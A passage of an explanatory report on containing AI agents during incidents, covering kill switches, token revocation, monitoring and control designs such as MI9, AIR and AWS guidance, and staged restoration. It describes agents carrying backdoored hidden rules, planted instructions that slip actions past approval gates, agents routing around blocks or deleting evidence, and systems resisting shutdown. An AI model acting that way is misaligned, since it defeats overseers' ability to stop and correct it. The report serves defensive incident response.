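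Blocking one well-chosen channel could be enough. If operators closed only the path from isolated agents back to networked ones, the 0.55 would become zero and the growth factor would fall to 0.75. But a narrow lever suits only operators who already know which path sustains the spread. Early in an incident they often don't, so closing all the paths between agents is safer.

### A shutdown that is slow or incomplete

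The example optimistically assumes that a shutdown stops all the harm, but copied tokens and queued payments can outlast it. If 10% of the wide harm continued after a shutdown, a shutdown would start to beat the wide cut at p = 0.60 instead of p = 0.30. If more than 14% continued, a shutdown would never be the best of the three, even if the shop were certain that the harm was wide. Staff who shut the agents down should therefore also revoke the agents' tokens.

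A shutdown can also take time to reach the agents. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, a practitioner's blog post, points out that the minimum loss from an incident is the rate of damage multiplied by the time a stop takes. An off switch is often a setting that passes through several systems, each checking for changes only every minute or so, and the delays can add up to three minutes. The post describes a switch that took 43 minutes, during which the agent filed 1,200 incorrect tickets, but it names no company and gives no evidence.

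If the harm is wide and costs $100,000 an hour, a three-minute delay costs $5,000 and a 43-minute delay costs about $72,000. While the slower lever takes effect, it is worth first applying one that works in seconds, even if it stops only part of the harm. The faster lever may be token revocation if the service checks tokens with their issuer, or a gateway block if it doesn't.

### Waiting for evidence

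Suppose the shop can search its logs for an hour and learn for certain whether the harm is wide. If it is narrow, staff can revoke one token for $500 an hour. If it is wide, they can shut everything down for $12,000. At p = 0.2, the expected loss after the search is $2,800 an hour, compared with $10,000 if the shop keeps the wide cut in place without finding out.

In an eight-hour incident, the shop's expected loss is $80,000 if it keeps the wide cut in place throughout. The expected loss falls to $29,600 if the shop makes the wide cut, searches for an hour and then adjusts, but it is $38,100 if the shop revokes only one token during the search. The shop should therefore search with the wide cut in place, provided the outbound block doesn't cut off the logs it needs.

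Real searches are less reliable. Suppose this one finds signs of spread 80% of the time when the harm is wide and wrongly finds them 10% of the time when it is narrow. After a positive result, the probability of wide harm rises from 20% to about 67%, and the shop should shut down. After a negative result, it falls to about 5%, and revoking one token is enough. The expected loss is then about $6,900 an hour. The search is useful because either result changes the choice. Spending another hour to move p from 0.15 to 0.20 might help with repairs but wouldn't change which lever to use.

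Research on ordinary computer intrusions supports the idea of switch points. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) models a defender who updates the probability of an intrusion from alerts and login attempts, and proves that an optimal policy is to act as soon as this probability passes a fixed level. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) separates the choice of action from its timing, and finds that the defender's possible beliefs divide into a region where acting is best and one where waiting is best.

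This research doesn't settle whether to begin with a light measure. In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021), the defender has to take measures in a set order. These include revoking user certificates, and the last is a block that disrupts the service along with the intrusion. The order is assumed in the mathematics, so the result can't show that it is right.

Waiting without using any lever is the worst option in the example. At p = 0.2, it costs $20,000 an hour plus the cost of the narrow harm. Waiting may also be common. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article on who should be able to halt AI systems, classified 1,213 incidents and found that no stop occurred in 80% of them, though some of those may have ended before anyone could act.

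### Starting narrow: MI9

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, make the case for starting with light restrictions. Their design, which comes from a risk team at the bank Barclays, monitors agents while they run and has four levels of containment:

1. **Monitoring.** The agent keeps working while software records more of what it does and a person checks high-risk decisions.
2. **Planning intervention.** The agent finishes its current task but can't set new goals or start new plans until someone has reviewed it.
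3. **Tool restriction.** The agent loses certain tools or gets read-only versions of them.
4. **Execution isolation.** The agent moves to a closed environment where its tools return realistic but fake results, so staff can watch it without any effect outside.

Emergency termination is for critical violations that these levels fail to contain. Wang and colleagues worry about the effects of an abrupt stop. If a bank stops a trading agent halfway through a set of trades, it may face losses that the remaining trades would have offset. Stopping an agent that supervises risk could leave a whole trading desk unchecked. Both risks raise the cost of a shutdown in the formula.

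MI9 can skip levels. Software picks a level based on the kind of violation and a score for the agent's autonomy, adaptability and persistence between sessions. The score combines 12 ratings, each from 0 to 3, into a number between 0 and 1, and agents with higher scores get stricter treatment for the same violation. In an example for an investment bank, a trading agent gets closer monitoring when it strays from its strategy by more than two standard deviations. It loses access to tools when it trades something it isn't permitted to trade, and goes into isolation when a position exceeds 150% of its limit.

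The score measures what the agent can do, not how far an incident has spread. A simple agent may get a low score and a mild response even though an intruder has copied its token and those of ten other agents. In another of the paper's examples, which is close to the refund shop, a customer support agent starts rewriting the company's refund policies during live chats. Its score of 0.71 triggers closer monitoring and a check for changes in behaviour. A shop in that position should also hold the agent's refunds, because otherwise it will pay out under the new policies while it monitors the agent.

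Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 of them harmless. It detected 99.81% of violations but blocked an average of only 57.8% before they were complete. Two combinations of existing monitoring and policy tools detected 93.98% and 68.52% of violations, and blocked 11.6% and 2.0% before they were complete.

These results provide little evidence about whether to start with a narrow restriction. A language model wrote the scenarios, another wrote the logs of how each system responded, and a language model scored them, so the restrictions were never tested on a real agent. The evaluation also didn't compare the four levels with each other or with an immediate shutdown. Even if the results are accurate, the gap between detecting and blocking is a problem for a light first step, because some harm gets through while the system is still observing the agent.

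### Starting wide: the latent compromise paper

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends the opposite order for incidents in which many agents in an organisation carry the same hidden rule, perhaps from a shared memory record or an add-on they all use. The agents behave normally for months, until a routine-looking email activates the rule and every agent that reads the email tries to delete whatever it can reach.

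Responders begin by taking away what the agents can do:

1. They revoke the credentials of agents and other automated software.
2. They deny all outbound traffic, and turn off automatic forwarding and synchronisation.
3. They make shared storage read-only.
4. They isolate the affected machines and groups of agents.

They can do all of this without knowing what activates the rule or where it is stored. They then save the logs, record the exact version of every component, and rebuild memories, indexes, add-ons and start-up files from trusted sources. Once they have replaced the credentials and tested the system, they restore network and messaging access in stages.

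In this scenario, there is a strong case against starting by restricting only the agents that have caused damage, because other agents that hold the rule would stay active. Even an agent without permission to delete files can pass the rule to one with that permission. Neither replacing the language model nor deleting the email would remove a rule stored in memory.

But the paper is an analysis without experiments, and as of early August 2026 it had found no public record of a complete attack of this kind. It also doesn't estimate how much the first steps would disrupt a working business. Making storage read-only, for example, would stop people as well as agents from saving files there.

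A wide restriction may also last longer than expected if lifting it depends on a repair. *The Law of Stop* describes how Anthropic suspended two of its models worldwide after an export-control directive restricted foreign access to them. The case didn't involve a runaway agent, but Anthropic restored access only after training a filter to block a bypass the government had pointed to, and it did so in stages.

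### Which start suits which incident

If the shop can change levers quickly and cheaply, staff can also use the switch points to decide whether to start narrow or wide. Once the evidence arrives, they will move to the same lever wherever they began, so only the loss before then differs. With the invented figures, starting with one token is better when p is below 0.08, and starting with the wide cut is better when p is above it. If reissuing all the tokens after a false alarm costs $3,000 and the evidence takes an hour to arrive, that threshold rises to about 0.12.

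Starting narrow makes sense when:

- the agent has its own credentials and memory, so a fault in it is unlikely to extend to others
- staff can reverse most of the harm
- interrupting the agent would itself be dangerous, as with the half-finished trades
- someone is watching and can widen the restriction within minutes

Starting with a wide restriction makes sense when agents share credentials or memory, when many copies of the same agent are running, or when the harm is permanent or spreading. It is also safer when an intruder may be involved. The six agencies describe a hypothetical support agent whose scheduling add-on is taken over by an intruder, who then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds. In another scenario, the intruder uses a trusted agent's identity, so the logs look legitimate and detection comes late. Normal-looking logs are therefore weak evidence that the harm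 is narrow.

Two recent incidents give some support for starting with a wide lever. Salesloft had to extend its revocations after its first estimate of the scope was too small, and OpenAI's first repair in July 2026 lasted less than two days. In both cases, though, the harm was wide. Incidents where a narrow lever worked at once attract less attention, so these two can't show how often starting with a narrow one fails.

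Zhan and colleagues ran 36 tests in which containment started from a single visible symptom, using three methods for deciding what to stop. Containment ended cleanly in 27 tests. All nine failures came from one workflow, in which the original fault had also fed a second branch that nobody had noticed. The choice of method made no difference because all three started from the same incomplete information.

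The benefit of precision was also modest. In 16 test conditions where healthy work was at risk, Zhan and colleagues compared a selective cut with quarantining everything affected. The selective cut preserved noticeably more work in five conditions, less in two, and about the same in the other nine. If that holds for other systems, an operator who is unsure how far the harm extends may lose less than expected by quarantining widely, though the loss in a particular business could still be much higher.

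A third approach is to classify the incident before choosing where to start. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says the response must match the incident's severity. For one class of serious incident, it lists shutting down networks and denying the AI system computing power. It separates these from "nuisance" cases, in which a system resists shutdown but lacks the ability or access that would make it hard to contain. This approach avoids a fixed rule about whether to start with a light or heavy response, but responders must classify the incident early, while the extent of the harm is still unknown.

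### Why poor visibility leads to excessive shutdown

Japan's AI Safety Institute sorts organisations by two abilities. Observability is how well they can follow an AI system's decisions, internal state and data flows as it runs. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of the system's behaviour to suit the situation.

| | Can control the system | Can't control the system |
|---|---|---|
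| **Can observe the system** | Ideal: staff find the fault and contain only that part | Limited control: staff see the fault but can't intervene |
| **Can't observe the system** | Limited observation: staff can intervene but don't know where, so they do too much | Unmanaged: staff can neither find the fault nor contain it |

When staff can't see which agent is causing harm, they typically shut down more than they need to. Suppose the shop runs ten agents that share one credential, and one of them is causing $20,000 of harm an hour. Turning off any agent costs $1,000 an hour. The service's log shows only the shared credential, so staff can't tell which agent is at fault. If they turn one off at random, they have a 10% chance of picking the right one, and the expected loss is $19,000 an hour. Turning off all ten stops the harm and costs $10,000 an hour. If the log identified the agent, they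 could turn off just that one for $1,000 an hour.

Nine of the ten agents were working properly, so the shutdown was excessive in hindsight. But it was the right decision given what the staff knew. Telling them to be more restrained next time would make matters worse unless someone also improved the logs.

According to the institute, a log designed around fixed components misses some of the changing data and outside services that an AI system uses, and the missing information may belong to another company. In the institute's hypothetical case of the factory agent that shipped goods at night, the model's developer says the model is normal, and the service provider reports only an unexpected command. The factory has neither company's records, so its investigation stalls.

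Better logs help less if the only control is an off switch, so the institute wants organisations to build in both detailed logging and more selective controls from the start. It also describes a future AI "incident judge" that would trace the cause and choose the smallest effective restriction, but it reports no tests of one. If the judge underestimated the extent of the harm, some of the harm would continue, so the judge would need a way to widen the restriction when its evidence was weak.

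## Triggering a lever, checking that it worked and lifting it

Selective controls are of little use in an emergency unless someone can apply them quickly. If the refund agent has its own payment token and the supervisor on duty is allowed to revoke it, the shop can act within minutes. Otherwise, staff may spend the first hour working out whose token it is and who can revoke it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of research on open agent systems, therefore recommends that companies plan recovery when they deploy an agent rather than after an incident.

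### What the shop needs beforehand

Each agent needs its own identity, so that revoking one agent's access leaves the others working. The shop also needs clean copies of its index that no agent can alter. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that an attack may target the backups. It advises keeping backup accounts out of ordinary agents' reach, preventing agents from expiring copies in bulk, and storing at least one copy offline or under separate administration.

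The gateway has to sit outside the agent's framework, the ready-made software that many developers use to build a harness. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks, five of which can pause an agent before an action until a person approves it. In all five, when an agent requested two actions in the same step and only one needed approval, the framework paused that one and carried out the other. For example, the refund agent might request a $600 refund and, in the same step, an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. The email would be sent even if the reviewer then rejected the refund.

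In live tests with real models, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked this way. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, which hid the gap, but planted instructions could reliably trigger it. Khan also built a gate outside the frameworks. When every action went through it, the gate blocked every leak and added about a millisecond to each change.

Somebody also needs the authority to act. OpenAI is now specifying who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve restoration. The shop might let any shift supervisor hold refunds or revoke the payment token, but let only the operations manager or a named deputy shut down every agent. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists other tasks that written instructions should cover, such as finding the affected sessions, deleting unsafe memories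 and telling users.

Drills show whether these controls work, and Amazon Web Services recommends one every quarter in *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*. The shop should time each drill from the alert to the first refund that the payment service refuses. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI systems, similarly calls for recording the order to stop and the actual stop as separate events and measuring the time between them. If the shop's measured time is 12 minutes, an agent that pays four wrong $60 refunds a minute costs the shop $2,880 in that time.

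### A person decides: OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded the software that monitors its models' written reasoning and actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software detecting something concerning, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

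The new rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. On June 27 the people on call had a genuine alert and advised letting the run continue. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that the alert was false. But they had found an explanation for it, and a responder who treats an explained alert as a false one could still make the same mistake.

A fast agent can also do a lot of damage in half an hour. At four wrong refunds a minute, the shop would lose $7,200 while someone checks, and twice that if the notification also took its full 30 minutes. The check also depends on someone responding. OpenAI is building software to end evaluations if the people it pages don't respond quickly, and Axios reports that the eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

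### Software decides: Amazon's guidance

AWS advises companies to begin by measuring each agent's normal behaviour. For a customer support agent, the measurements might be how many emails it sends and how often it retrieves records across different customers. An alarm goes off when a measurement leaves its usual range. If the alarm is severe enough, software isolates the agent in three steps:

1. It saves the agent's memory, open sessions and pending operations.
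2. It attaches a policy that denies everything to the agent's role, the identity through which the agent uses Amazon's services. The role itself stays in place for investigators.
3. It notifies other workflows that depend on the agent, so that they can switch to a safe fallback.

According to AWS, this takes minutes, while an agent may keep running for hours if stopping it has to wait for a person, but the guidance includes no measurements to support that. AWS also warns that people often stop an agent's process without revoking its credentials, which lets somebody restart the agent with all its old permissions.

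The refund shop would have to add a step, because a policy on an Amazon role has no effect on a token for an outside payment service. It would also need another way to catch errors that look normal, because an agent that follows a false returns policy at its usual pace may stay within its usual range. The range also adapts to the agent's behaviour over time, so a slow rise in wrong refunds could become part of it.

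### The agent decides: AIR

AIR, the design by Xiao and colleagues, puts incident response inside the agent's loop. Each rule names a tool, describes an incident in plain language and gives instructions for repairing it. In one example, a coding agent asked to tidy a project copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. Because the agent has just run code, AIR has it check whether a sensitive file is now exposed. The agent finds the copy, deletes it and looks for others. AIR then ends the task and has the agent write a new rule to block similar plans.

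Xiao and colleagues tested this on three agents, all using GPT-5.

| Agent | Incidents detected | Incidents repaired | Average time to check and respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 542 of 567 | All 122 that allowed repair | 17 seconds |
| Simulated household robot | 143 of 143 | 92% | 31 seconds |
| Browser agent | 44 of 47 | 98% of those detected | 38 seconds |

The 85 harmless tasks produced no false alarms, although the browser agent completed only eight of its 35. The new rules also reduced incidents, from 54 to six and then to none over three rounds of 100 coding tasks. When the agents had to devise their own repairs instead of following written instructions, success fell sharply, to 81% for the robot and 77% for the browser agent.

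AIR's weakness is that the suspected agent also handles the response. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR can become less reliable on complex tasks. It may be good enough for an honest mistake, but an agent that is following planted instructions may conclude that nothing is wrong, or delete evidence in the name of repair.

AIR also acts only after the harmful step. The other 445 coding incidents were of irreversible kinds, such as posting a sensitive file online. The shop could use AIR for small mistakes, but it would still need a trigger that doesn't rely on the agent.

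### False alarms against delay

Suppose the shop can either revoke the payment token automatically when an alarm goes off or have a person check for 30 minutes first. Revoking it immediately saves $7,200 if the alarm is real. Whether or not it is real, the shop loses half an hour of the agent's work, which costs $250 at the $500 an hour assumed earlier for revoking one token. Automatic revocation is therefore cheaper if at least one alarm in 29 is real.

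The wide cut, at $6,000 an hour, would cost $3,000 for the same half hour. More than four in ten alarms would then have to be real to justify the cut, unless they pointed to much greater harm. So it makes sense to let software apply narrow, reversible levers and leave most wide ones to people.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested a narrow automatic response that used decoys. When an attacker logged in to a fake service, the system revoked the attacker's access and refused its next request within 303 milliseconds after the login began. A legitimate client running at the same time completed all 100 of its requests.

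Decoys should produce few false alarms because honest users have no reason to touch them. But in another of the tests, a legitimate AI agent that already had a working key picked up a decoy key, used it and lost its access. Ghifiardi recommends treating such an alarm as strong but not conclusive evidence, and keeping the response limited and easy to reverse. The system in the tests blocked only the client that set off the alarm, for 15 minutes. Each test was run once, in a small laboratory with small models, so the results show that this kind of false alarm can happen but not how often.

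### One product: MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch

The Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, lets operators choose how much to stop. The shop could stop a single request for a $600 refund, the session with a customer whose email contains planted instructions, one running agent, or every agent in the shop's account (the tenant).

According to MuleSoft, quarantining an agent blocks it at all of the company's model proxies, the relays between agents and their models. Other agents also refuse its requests. The product records who intervened, at what level and when. A single "Restore" command returns the agent to its exact earlier state. The company says a false alarm therefore takes only seconds to undo, so operators can act on a suspicion.

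MuleSoft gives no test results for these claims. The few seconds can cover only the restoring, since somebody must first find out that the alarm was false. Returning to the exact earlier state is right only after a false alarm, because after a real one it could bring back the conversation that contains the planted instructions. The shop would still have to check anything that doesn't run through these proxies, such as the payment service's overnight batch.

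### Checking that the lever worked

In all six frameworks that Khan tested, an action could still complete after the software had reported that it was cancelled. Staff therefore need better proof than a confirmation message. They can get it in four steps:

1. Attempt something harmless that the lever should prevent, by the route the agent uses. If the shop has revoked the payment token, staff can try to refund one cent on a test order. They should also send an ordinary request from a healthy agent to make sure that it still works.
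2. Read the payment service's own log. It should show the refused test and no successful refund under the agent's token since the stop. The time of the last successful refund shows how long the lever really took.
3. Look for subagents, scheduled jobs and queued payments, and stop each of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that stopping an agent may require action against every one of its subagents.
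4. Watch for the same effect by another path. The shop should track all the money and credit it gives customers, from every account, because an agent that can't issue refunds may turn to discount codes.

The first test in Ghifiardi's work is a good model for checking a lever, because the attacker's token was valid throughout. The service accepted it before the alert and refused it afterwards, so the refusal could only have come from the lever. Staff can check an index freeze by repeating the search that used to return the false policy, and a block on outgoing mail by having the agent write to an address they control.

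One passed test isn't enough to show that a control will keep working. OpenAI's first repair in July seemed to hold until agents found another flaw. OpenAI is now adding software that regularly tests whether its controls still work, and the shop could likewise repeat its one-cent refund test every hour.

### Saving evidence before or after containment

AWS puts the snapshot before the revocation, which makes sense when software can take it in seconds. If a person needs ten minutes to copy the agent's memory by hand, waiting costs the shop another $2,400 in wrong refunds.

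Whether to take the snapshot before or after pulling a lever should depend on what the lever destroys. The shop can revoke a token or hold calls at the gateway immediately, but it should take the snapshot soon afterwards, because an agent that is still running may condense its context or rewrite its notes. Killing the process, clearing caches and rolling back the index have to come after the snapshot.

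*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends storing logs outside the agent's systems and recording a hash of each component. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes. The components include the model, start-up instructions, add-ons, memories, indexes and policy settings, because comparing only the models can miss the most likely places for a fault. Ghifiardi notes that anyone who can replace all the evidence can also recalculate unsigned hashes, so investigators should keep these hashes where no agent can write.

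### The EU rule against altering a system

In the European Union, changing a system too early could also break the law. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to property and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

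A provider normally has 15 days to submit a report, but only ten for a death and two for critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first, so it can inform the authorities quickly and then begin work on the system.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "altering" broadly. Its examples include changing the configuration of a component involved in the incident, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. Editing an agent's standing instructions could therefore count as altering the system. Revoking the agent's token at an outside service looks safer because it leaves the AI system unchanged, but the draft doesn't discuss this. Article 73 restricts investigations and doesn't mention emergency containment, so it gives a provider no good reason to let harm continue while preparing a report.

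For now the duty probably has little effect. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that most remaining parts of the Act began to apply on August 2, 2026, but that an amendment postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems covered by product-safety law. Even then, an agent that only handles refunds is unlikely to count as high-risk.

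### Restoring one ability at a time

When the shop applies a lever, it should write down the condition for lifting it, before customers and managers start asking for the service back.

| Lever | Condition for lifting it | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Token revocation | Staff know who or what misused the token and have corrected it | A new token that can only look up payments |
| Index freeze | Staff have removed the bad entry and its derivatives, and have fixed or blocked its source | New entries from one trusted source |
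| Channel block | Staff have dealt with the harmful content and restarted every conversation that received it | A few known senders or recipients |
| Proposal-only mode | Reviewers have found no serious error in a set number of proposals | Small refunds without review, up to a daily limit |

Staff could restore the refund agent's abilities one at a time, letting it first look up orders, then draft replies, then propose refunds, and later pay the small ones itself. If they restore several abilities at once and the harm returns, they won't know which one to remove. The agent should start with a new conversation and new credentials, and staff should stop it from synchronising its memory with agents that nobody has cleaned yet.

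AWS wants more than one person to authorise restoration, which makes it harder for a single manager under pressure to restart an agent too soon. Since its early restart in July, OpenAI has decided on each workload separately, with extra monitoring and limits on network access. Even lower-risk hacking tests don't get automatic clearance.

Starting with a small share of the work limits the damage if the repair has failed, but staff may also take longer to notice the failure. Suppose the agent restarts with 30 claims an hour, as many as one person can review. If the fault still affects one refund in ten, the chance that all 30 look fine is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%, so a clean first hour is good evidence against a fault that common. If it affects one in 100, the chance is about 74%, and the shop would need about 300 clean refunds, or ten hours, to be equally confident.

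This calculation assumes that the fault occurs at random. A fault that depends on a particular phrase or an unusual order could stay hidden for weeks, so staff should also test a copy of the agent on the claims that went wrong the first time.

### What to do with held messages and proposals

Proposals made before the repair may rest on the false policy, so the shop should cancel them and have the agent process those claims again. That includes proposals that a reviewer has approved but the gateway hasn't sent.

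*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested software on 112 scripted operations that had been approved earlier, but where the permission behind the approval had since expired, changed or become impossible to check. Software that relied on the earlier approval let all 112 through. Software that checked again at the moment of action refused all 112, and it still allowed recovery in all 16 cases where the permission was valid. In another 16 cases, recovery went ahead after the software refreshed out-of-date information.

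Resuming a paused agent can also repeat work it has already finished. Khan found that in LangGraph, a widely used framework, an action taken just before a pause ran again when the agent resumed, because the software restarted the whole step. Three other frameworks avoided this by keeping a record of completed work. The shop can prevent duplicate refunds by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment service reject any number it has already processed.

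Staff should read held outgoing emails before releasing them and delete any that promise a refund under the false policy. They can return incoming claims to the agent in batches, oldest first, and leave the malicious messages in quarantine. If 120 claims arrive an hour and the inbox was closed for eight hours, 960 are waiting. An agent that can handle 150 an hour reduces that backlog by only 30 an hour, so it needs 32 hours to catch up.

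During those hours the agent will be busier than usual, which may set off the same alarm that stopped it before. It is safer to release the claims more slowly and have staff handle the most urgent ones by hand than to raise the alarm's threshold until the backlog is gone, because a higher threshold might hide a return of the fault.
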